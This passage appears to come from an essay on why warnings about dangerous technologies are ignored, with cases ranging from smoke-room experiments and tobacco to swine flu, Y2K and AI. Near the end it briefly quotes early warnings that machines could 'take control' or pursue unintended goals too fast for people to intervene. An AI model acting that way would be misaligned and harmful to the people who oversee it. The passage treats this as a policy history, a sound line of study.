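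Parents also had trouble acting alone. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would want for giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed on, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. Many of them used TikTok partly because others did, and a law can change that more easily than a family can.

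### The lags under each reading

For mental health, the dates depend on which early warning counts as credible. The table dates official recognition from Albanese's promise and binding action from when the Australian law took effect.

| First warning | Recognition lag | Action lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pediatricians' report, March 2011 | 13 years 5 months | 1 year 3 months | 14 years 8 months |
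| Twenge's article, August 2017 | 7 years 1 month | 1 year 3 months | 8 years 4 months |

The American recognition lag is 12 years and two months if it runs from the 2011 report to Murthy's advisory.

If the harm is real and large, Australia missed it for most of a generation. Someone who was 13 when the pediatricians published their report was 27 when the law took effect. The law would also be doing little so far. If using social media worsened a child's mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, several times the effect found in adults, cutting the share of children who use it by 4.4 percentage points would improve the average by only 0.013 standard deviations.

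If the harm is small, there was no serious danger to recognize in 2011, so the long lag was not a failure. Australia would then have acted before there was decisive evidence, to prevent a harm that hardly justified the effort. That would still not be a false alarm as defined here, because nobody has shown with high confidence that the danger does not exist.

Different dates matter if the harm falls mainly on a vulnerable minority. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of suicide and self-harm material on Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022 a coroner found that such material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Britain passed its Online Safety Act a year later, and the duty to keep such material away from children took effect in July 2025, seven years and eight months after she died. The case for this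 duty does not depend on the average effect of social media, because the duty covers the material most likely to hurt vulnerable children.

Australia's two-year study could still provide some of the missing evidence about under-16s, but it will be hard to learn much from it unless many more of them stop using social media.

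## Why people who see the signs do not act

In several of the earlier cases, someone who could have acted had heard the warning. Facebook staff, for example, met Aela Callan almost four years before the army's killings in Myanmar. Since the 1960s, psychologists have often staged emergencies to study why people who notice a danger do not act on it.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while white smoke entered the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three who didn't know to expect the smoke, and others each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and kept writing.

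| Who was in the room | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% of students |
| Three students | 38% of groups (3 of 8) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% of students |

The figure for groups of three is the share of groups in which at least one student reported the smoke. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) describes it as a share of participants, but only 3 of the 24 students in those groups reported the smoke. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, at least one student would have done so in 98 per cent of the groups.

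Most students who had stayed in the smoke-filled room said afterwards that they had not thought there was a fire. Some had taken the smoke for steam. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had looked at the others, seen calm faces and decided that the smoke was harmless. This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their doubts and mistake one another's silence for confidence.

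Besides pluralistic ignorance, groups can be slow to act because each person can assume that someone else will deal with the problem, which Latané and Darley called diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O’Mahony) describes another of their experiments from 1968, in which students in separate rooms heard someone over an intercom apparently having a seizure. The students took longer to get help when they believed more people were listening, even though they could not tell how anyone else was reacting and so could not be misled by others' calm.

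### Later experiments and real emergencies

The finding that people help less when others are present has held up well. In a 1981 review that Barleben and O'Mahony summarize, people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, which they attribute to people recognizing such emergencies faster and more clearly. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies at all.

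Recordings of real fights are more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 conflicts filmed by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91 per cent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and about four stepped in, but somebody was more likely to help when the crowd was larger.

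An alarm bell is easier to misread than a street fight, because it could mean a fire, a drill or burnt toast. The evacuation researcher Natalie van der Wal has watched hundreds of videos of real evacuations. In TU Delft's *safety first evacuating with common sense*, she says that many people who hear an alarm without a spoken message do nothing at first and look at each other. They head for safety immediately only if they can see or feel the threat.

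Other people's inaction seems to matter most when the signs are ambiguous, and the early signs of a dangerous technology usually are. Low ozone readings could have come from a faulty instrument, and Szilard's chain reaction could have been impossible. But the experiments on inaction are only a rough guide to how governments behave, because they put strangers together for a few minutes, while officials have years to talk to each other. Experts may also be less easily swayed. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on what others told them.

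### Yudkowsky's argument that AI has no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the smoke experiment in 2017 to argue against waiting for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. His argument has four premises:

1. People who see an ambiguous danger hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, yet people find it easier to leave when they hear the alarm.
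2. A fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.
3. Nothing will do the same for AGI before AGI exists, because experts will be able to dispute every earlier sign.
4. People who put off working on the problem until there is such a signal will therefore start too late.

Most of Yudkowsky's essay argues that every sign will be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that machines were getting closer to general intelligence or that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. They could explain away later successes in the same way.

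Yudkowsky also argued that even leading experts cannot see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were judging the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt. It would always feel hard, because companies pay researchers to do what is only just possible. At one conference, after most of a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far away, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

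### Grace's reply

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that fire alarms do not work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with passive actors stayed in the room even though an alarm rang as well. Grace also described the Woolworths fire of 1979, which killed ten people, all in the store's restaurant. Some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though she was unsure how well the evidence supported this explanation.

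Kinateder and Warren provide stronger evidence for her view. They had 150 people do a dull picture-matching task, one at a time, and set off a fire alarm while each person was working. Half were in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it.

| Companion | Left when the alarm rang |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 50 |
| Someone who left | 38 of 50 |
| Someone who ignored the alarm | 9 of 50 |

After the alarm sounded, a passive companion cut the share of people who left from 52 to 18 per cent. This suggests the alarm had not made it common knowledge that leaving was acceptable, because if it had, a passive companion should have made little difference. A companion who walked out raised the share to 76 per cent, so one person who acts can prompt others to leave when the alarm alone does not.

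Grace thinks alarms get people out of buildings mostly in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in a school or dormitory they mean that someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. They also let a nervous person justify leaving without relying on their own judgement.

She argues that concern usually builds in steps. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees, and somebody gets up to look. Everyone relaxes if that person finds nothing; otherwise the next remark is more serious. She could not identify a single moment that made it acceptable to worry about nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer or climate change, yet people worried about all of them.

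Her last point is that people build fire alarms. Someone who writes an evacuation rule months before a fire does not look frightened, and neither do those who later obey it. An organization can do the same for other dangers by deciding in advance what will count as a signal. Capability triggers for AI are based on this idea.

### Which premises survive

Passive companions clearly make people less likely to act, but nobody has shown that fear of looking foolish is the main reason. Students in the seizure experiment reacted more slowly when they thought others were listening, even though none of those listeners could see them. Grace suggests that walking out of a room is also awkward because it looks like a bid to lead the group. Groups may even judge danger better than individuals do, since the smoke in the other experiment was harmless.

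Many people ignore alarms, so the claim about how alarms work is mostly wrong. The claim that experts will dispute every sign of AGI does not depend on that one, and it fits the history of other technologies. In 1939, for example, even most physicists who accepted that a chain reaction was possible did not expect a bomb soon.

Yudkowsky's last premise is too strong if it means that people will not act without an alarm. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 had seen no accident and no decisive finding. But people can also reach the wrong answer through the gradual process that Grace describes. Doctors, officials and companies discussed leaded petrol at length in 1925 and 1926, after which it went back on sale. Yudkowsky's explanation is therefore weaker than his practical advice, which is not to wait for a sign that everyone accepts, because there may never be one.

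### Warnings that stall inside organizations

A warning can also fail because it reaches someone who has no clear duty to act on it, as when Lyman Briggs filed away the MAUD report. A more harmful case began in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling too early. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and was not damaged.

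Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well damage the core. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions. According to the presidential commission that later investigated, another department had questions about the change and passed them to a manager, who never resolved them. The instructions had not gone out by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor running close to full power. The operators cut back the cooling in the same way, and about half of the core melted.

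In other cases, several people each hold part of the evidence but do not combine it, as when Jonathan Shanklin's letter to NASA went unanswered. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who reconstructed the accidents in 1993, found that hospitals were often unaware of the accidents elsewhere.

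In March 1986 a hospital in Tyler, Texas, asked the manufacturer about a patient's injury. The company replied that it knew of no earlier overdoses, although it had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer. The hospital started using the machine again, and in April a second patient received a fatal overdose. A hospital that knew of only one unexplained injury could take it for a freak accident, but knowing of four such injuries would have given it good reason to switch the machine off.

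These failures require a different remedy from the one for pluralistic ignorance. Dunn put his warning in writing and pressed for a change, so he was not afraid of looking foolish. He needed a named person who had to answer him by a certain date, and the hospitals needed a shared register of accidents.

### Companies that manufacture doubt

Some organizations work to keep the evidence looking uncertain. Studies published in Britain and the United States in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. That December the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and agreed on a joint public relations campaign.

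On 4 January 1954, eleven months after Teague's survey, R. J. Reynolds and other companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It denied there was proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised money for research. Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product."

The tobacco companies could delay action without winning the scientific argument, because a smoker or a senator who believed that scientists were still divided had a respectable reason to wait. They had much the same effect as the two actors in the smoke-filled room, who had been told to stay calm and whose calm discouraged others from acting. The Surgeon General concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress required warnings on cigarette packets from January 1966, more than 15 years after the first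 large studies.

The asbestos industry had earlier relied more on silence. In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at another asbestos company that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The European Environment Agency dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, 37 years before that letter.

A company that disputes the evidence may sincerely doubt it. DuPont disputed the case for deep cuts in CFCs but gave up the business soon after new evidence appeared. The best test of sincerity is whether a company's private documents contradict its public statements. Outsiders can rarely apply this test in time, because the documents tend to come out decades later, through lawsuits and leaks.

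### Three shocks compared

Many people expect a disaster to overcome all of these obstacles. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) collects cases that help to check this, though AI Impacts says it did not read every source thoroughly. Some are warning shots, like the deaths at the New Jersey lead plant in 1924. A trigger event is a shocking, highly publicized incident that vividly shows the public a serious problem. Unlike a warning shot, it does not have to hurt anyone, and it need not have much to do with the policy that follows.

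| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Mad cow disease, mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Too small to measure | About 30 deaths within three months; perhaps 9,000 later from cancer, a disputed figure | Fatal brain disease in people who had eaten infected beef |
| Policy affected | American nuclear power | European and Soviet nuclear power | Genetically modified food in Europe |
| Relevance to that policy | High | High | Low |
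| What followed | Stricter rules, and no new plants begun for decades | Italy closed its plants; two treaties on nuclear accidents | Supermarkets removed products; national bans and a de facto EU moratorium |

The response to nuclear accidents did not match the harm they caused. Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on health, yet people often blame it for ending the growth of American nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that regulators were already tightening the rules and that companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident. Chernobyl did far more damage and turned many Europeans against nuclear power, but France kept its large nuclear industry.

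Mad cow disease spread because farmers gave their cattle feed made from the remains of other cattle, and it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught the disease from it. Large shipments of genetically modified soya from America began to arrive in Europe later that year. People who had just learned that officials were wrong about beef had some reason to distrust them about soya, and were ready to listen to campaigners against it.

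This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on timing. AI Impacts lists the same consequences for the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, and its evidence cannot separate the effects of the two events.

People can easily give a shock too much credit. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, but countries signed it before the British paper that reported the hole appeared.

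### When a shock changes policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when people see a problem, someone has a worked-out proposal, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A disaster makes people see the problem and may improve the politics, but it cannot supply the proposal. In 1997 Thomas Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that they had more effect when organized groups were ready to use them.

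The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how much preparation helps. The tanker hit a reef in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 10 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a decade, so it had proposals ready, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act phased in double hulls for tankers. Congress had no bill ready when the lead workers died in 1924, and only local bans followed.

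Sometimes a government acts only after several scandals. In 1964 Americans learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. According to AI Impacts, hearings and lawsuits followed, and more research hospitals set up review committees, but the National Institutes of Health avoided responsibility. In 1971 news broke that researchers had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis. In 1972 the press revealed that a government study had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and review boards became compulsory at institutions that receive federal research money. The law came ten years after the first scandal, which had been just as relevant as the later ones.

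A shock also has less effect when people can argue about its cause. Climate change may make a particular heatwave or flood more likely, but that event could also have happened without it. AI Impacts reports mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more concerned about the climate, and even less clear evidence that it changes policy.

### The doubt raised by COVID-19

COVID-19 is the hardest case for anyone who expects a large enough disaster to bring the right rules. It killed millions of people, and the virus may have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Even people who reject that explanation could see how much damage a new virus can do. Some laboratories do gain-of-function research, which means deliberately making viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI cited the weak policy response to this research as evidence that warning shots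 from AI would probably not change much either. AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on the research by December 2023.

That judgment is now partly out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause on it elsewhere until the government had written a new policy. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and relied mainly on control over federal funding, which gives the government little leverage over privately funded or foreign laboratories.

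The delay fits the research on focusing events fairly well. Nobody could prove where the virus came from, and Americans soon divided over the question along party lines. Virologists, whom officials would normally consult, also disagreed about whether the virus research was worth the risk. Governments meanwhile acted much faster to fight the current pandemic than to prevent the next one, spending enormous sums on vaccines, lockdowns and hospitals.

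## False alarms, hindsight and the choice of cases

Some warnings are wrong, and critics of environmental regulation say governments often act on them anyway. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume of case studies, the editors invited industry representatives to send in examples of this, but no suitable ones emerged.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner later searched for examples themselves. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. Hansen and Tickner present the results at greater length in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the agency's 2013 volume.

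A case had to meet two conditions to count as a false alarm. First, regulators had to have suspected a risk and imposed a measure to reduce it, such as a ban or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence had to give "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national agencies, and finally for journal articles. The totals for their list of cases follow.

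| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites, which prevent food poisoning but can form carcinogens |
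| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases they accepted have little in common:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted, because it expected a disease called southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
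- In 1977 the United States required warning labels for saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people.
- In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilize canned bacon with radiation, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They gave no new approvals for irradiated food until the early 1980s, although later reviews found it safe to eat.

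The blight and the flu are awkward examples of false alarms because both dangers existed. The forecasts were wrong about how much harm the two would do, which is a different mistake from being wrong about whether a sweetener causes cancer.

### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. They had also counted a risk as real partly because a company had contaminated its own product. These criteria could classify even a non-existent danger as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

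The list gives Cox some support. The 28 "real" risks include traces of benzene in Perrier water, and monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. But they also include damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, which critics of regulation called false alarms but which are now beyond serious doubt. Some classifications are too cautious, such as treating the human form of mad cow disease as unsettled.

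The researchers replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that interpreting the evidence is partly subjective and that others might sort the cases differently. They remain confident that only a few of the 88 are genuine false alarms.

### How much the definition matters

The share of false alarms depends heavily on which cases one leaves out.

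| Cases counted | False alarms | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alleged false alarms | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Without those that nobody regulated | 4 | 77 | 5% |
| Without the unsettled ones either | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Only clearly real or clearly false | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| The same, if half the "real" risks are in fact uncertain | 4 | 18 | 22% |
| All regulated cases, if every unsettled risk proves unreal | 36 | 77 | 47% |

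The fifth line illustrates Cox's objection, though he did not estimate how many cases it affects. The last line is an extreme assumption. The strictest and loosest definitions still differ by a factor of nine, even though both use the same 88 cases.

None of these percentages measures how often regulations were mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner started from accusations, many of them made by opponents of regulation. They took 28 of the 88 cases at least partly from an edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). A list of accusations leaves out sensible regulations that nobody complained about and mistaken ones that nobody noticed. It is fairly good evidence that most accusations of overreaction fail, but it cannot support Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between"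 compared with misses.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, because its cases were chosen before anyone could know the outcome of many of them. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, the sample was 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed in 1977. Decades later, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or 42 per cent, invalid. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent, because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them.

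Mazur also found that true and false warnings often differed from the start. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were right more often than those from a government agent or a citizens' group. Warnings were also right more often when the news was not already full of other scares. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was right.

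### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In late January 1976 a dozen soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some of the sick had a new flu virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), blood tests later showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, though nobody found a case outside the base. David Sencer directed the CDC, and he and Donald Millar ran the vaccination campaign that followed.

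Experts had several reasons to expect a pandemic. Big flu epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, dangerous strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy, and as far as anyone knew, a new strain had always caused a major epidemic. They also had little time. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the supply for the next winter. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did, they could not resume production for several months.

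On 13 March Sencer recommended enough vaccine for the entire population. President Gerald Ford agreed on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. The pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a financial loss, it would be worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent.

The campaign vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, though Hansen and Tickner give 40 million and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, gives 43 million. Swine flu did not return, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. The government stopped the campaign on 16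 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a figure of one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 among 45 million.

The federal health department spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. In February 1977 a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

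Sencer and Millar still defend the decision because they think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Experience from the 1957 pandemic partly supports their view, since doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before massive outbreaks began.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) make the most useful criticism in *Reflections*, the closing part of their study of the affair. They point out that Sencer had tied two decisions together. The government had to decide within weeks whether to make the vaccine, but it could have decided much later whether to vaccinate people. A CDC adviser had proposed storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have named a trigger in advance, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Some sceptical state officials told them that the states could have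 planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of such a trigger.

The 7 per cent calculation supports this criticism as well as Sencer's defence. It shows that the government was right to pay for the vaccine. But officials could have kept most of the benefit by waiting for a second outbreak before using it, unless the virus then spread faster than health workers could vaccinate. By October, eight months had passed without a second outbreak, and a study of six British volunteers had found that the virus caused at most minor symptoms. Vaccinating 45 million people was probably a mistake, even on what officials knew that autumn.

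### The year-2000 bug

Most Americans were never vaccinated against swine flu, so vaccination cannot explain why it didn't appear. When people take thorough precautions and nothing goes wrong, it is harder to tell whether the precautions worked or the alarm was false.

For decades, programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1940 would subtract 40 from 99 and correctly get 59. A year later it would subtract 40 from 00 and get minus 40. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, published a warning about this in 1971, but most organizations didn't start repairs until the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the repairs.

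The year 2000 computer bug was real, although very little broke on 1 January 2000 and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. A grocer in Michigan had already sued over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been fixed miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

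It is less clear how much harm the repairs prevented. The best evidence would come from comparing organizations that prepared with similar ones that did not. Italy, Russia and many small businesses did much less than the United States and had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin has used such comparisons to argue that many organizations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. But countries that started late relied less on old computers and benefited from repairs that American software companies had already made. The comparison suggests that much of the money was wasted on minor systems, but not that banks could safely have left their main systems alone, since many had found faults by setting the clocks forward in tests.

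When a warning leads to expensive preparations and no disaster follows, the record may not show whether the preparations worked or the threat was never real. Governments that prevent disasters therefore get less credit than they deserve, and historians who treat every warning without a subsequent disaster as a false alarm will count too many.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing how a story ended also changes how likely the ending seems. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Other groups read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in a stalemate, and they also rated the outcome they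 had read about as more likely than people who had not been told the result.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the result. Their answers were still biased towards it. Knowing the result had also changed which facts in the story they thought important. In another study that year, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, if students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had.

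Someone who knows that leaded petrol poisoned children will similarly find the first warnings about it more convincing than an official could have in 1922. Resolving to be fair does not remove the bias, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed. A better safeguard is to look for probabilities that people wrote down at the time, but these are rare. Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer and the assistant health secretary were proud of having refused to put a number on the chance of a swine flu pandemic, so nobody can now check whether they judged the risk well and were unlucky.

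### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described a related problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, the United States had broken Japan's diplomatic code and had much information about its intentions. In September, for example, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report exactly where warships lay in the harbour. On the morning of the attack, a radar station detected the approaching aircraft.

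Wohlstetter called such clues signals, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them noise. Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Other evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or on the Soviet Union, and only the first of these took place. The officer who heard about the radar contact thought it was a flight of American bombers due from California. After the attack, investigators could pick out the few messages about Hawaii and ask how anyone had missed them.

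Her account does not excuse everyone. Washington had warned its Pacific commanders on 27 November that war might be close, but the army in Hawaii prepared mainly for sabotage. Her account does show that the number of signals in the files is a poor measure of how visible the danger was, so a fair test must also count the messages that pointed elsewhere.

### Why almost every disaster had a warning

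People mostly study a warning because something happened afterwards. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies in the two *Late lessons* volumes describe precautionary action.

Suppose companies introduced 1,000 new technologies and 20 of them proved disastrous. Somebody with relevant knowledge warned about 19 of those 20, but somebody with relevant knowledge also warned about one in five of the 980 harmless ones.

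| | Disastrous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 19 | 196 | 215 |
| Nobody warned | 1 | 784 | 785 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An official at the time heard 215 warnings, and 196 of them, or 91 per cent, were wrong. A historian who studies only the 20 disasters leaves out these false alarms, finds that 95 per cent of the disasters had a warning, and may conclude that officials did not listen.

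The warnings in this example are still useful. A technology has about a one in 11 chance of being disastrous if there has been a warning about it, and about a one in 785 chance if there hasn't. If precautions always work, acting on all 215 warnings prevents 19 disasters, which is worthwhile if a disaster costs more than about 11 times as much as a precaution. A government could reasonably act on every warning about epidemics that might kill millions, and on very few about minor rashes, even if the share of false alarms were the same for both.

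That calculation leaves out how a false alarm affects the next warning. Mazur counts lost credibility among the harms, along with wasted money and needless fear, because regulators who have lost the public's trust are less able to deal with the next danger. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms can also lead to useful research, and they credit the swine flu campaign with producing a national system for monitoring disease. Some of that benefit could have been gained for less money, since a government can set up such a system without vaccinating anyone.

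A fairer estimate of reliability would include all the warnings that experts published in some past period, whatever happened next, and check how each one turned out. Mazur's study comes closest to this, but he could count only warnings that had become public controversies.

### What a historical analogy can bear

The experts who expected a swine flu pandemic relied mainly on three earlier flu pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. People who compare a new technology with an old one often have only one case. Artificial intelligence is most often compared with nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that comparison.

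Critics of the analogy point out that a nuclear weapon is one kind of device with one purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree more about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that most of the 43 works do not depend on the two technologies being very similar. She identifies three uses for the analogy.

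The nuclear case can supply concepts. One proposal for AI adapts mutual assured destruction, in which two countries hold back because each could destroy the other. Under the proposal, rivals would be deterred from seizing a lead in AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. The nuclear case can also provide cautionary examples. Some researchers conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject any agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. And it can widen the range of policies people will discuss, because governments in 1946 seriously considered giving an international agency control of all dangerous nuclear work.

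All three uses are reasonable because the analogy need only show that something is possible or worth checking. It is much weaker as evidence of what will probably happen. Hatz's review shows how easily people draw different lessons from the same events. Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that secrets would leak too quickly to allow much time for safety research. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can do harm by damaging the trust that countries need to cooperate.

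Forty-three works about nuclear weapons all describe the history of one technology, so their agreement on a lesson does not count as 43 separate pieces of evidence. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, which favours writers who already found the comparison useful. To learn whether secrecy or international control usually works, researchers would have to examine many technologies, including ones few people remember because nothing went wrong.

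## When AI came to be treated as serious

The five dates are harder to establish for AI than for lead or CFCs because people warned about AI decades before it could do any harm and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, explained in *Science* in 1960 how this might happen. A machine could pursue the goal people had given it instead of the one they meant, and act too fast for them to step in. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken wartime codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, added that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines.

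Wiener's article is the best candidate for the first warning because he described a mechanism. But like Szilard's 1934 patent, it concerned something nobody knew how to build, so a long lag after 1960 doesn't show negligence. July 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, is a more useful starting point because neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, were improving quickly by then.

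### Alarm without an accident, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had thought that machines more capable than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed this.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They were reasoning from how fast the models had improved rather than from any accident, much as the biologists of 1974 had reasoned from what their new technique could do.

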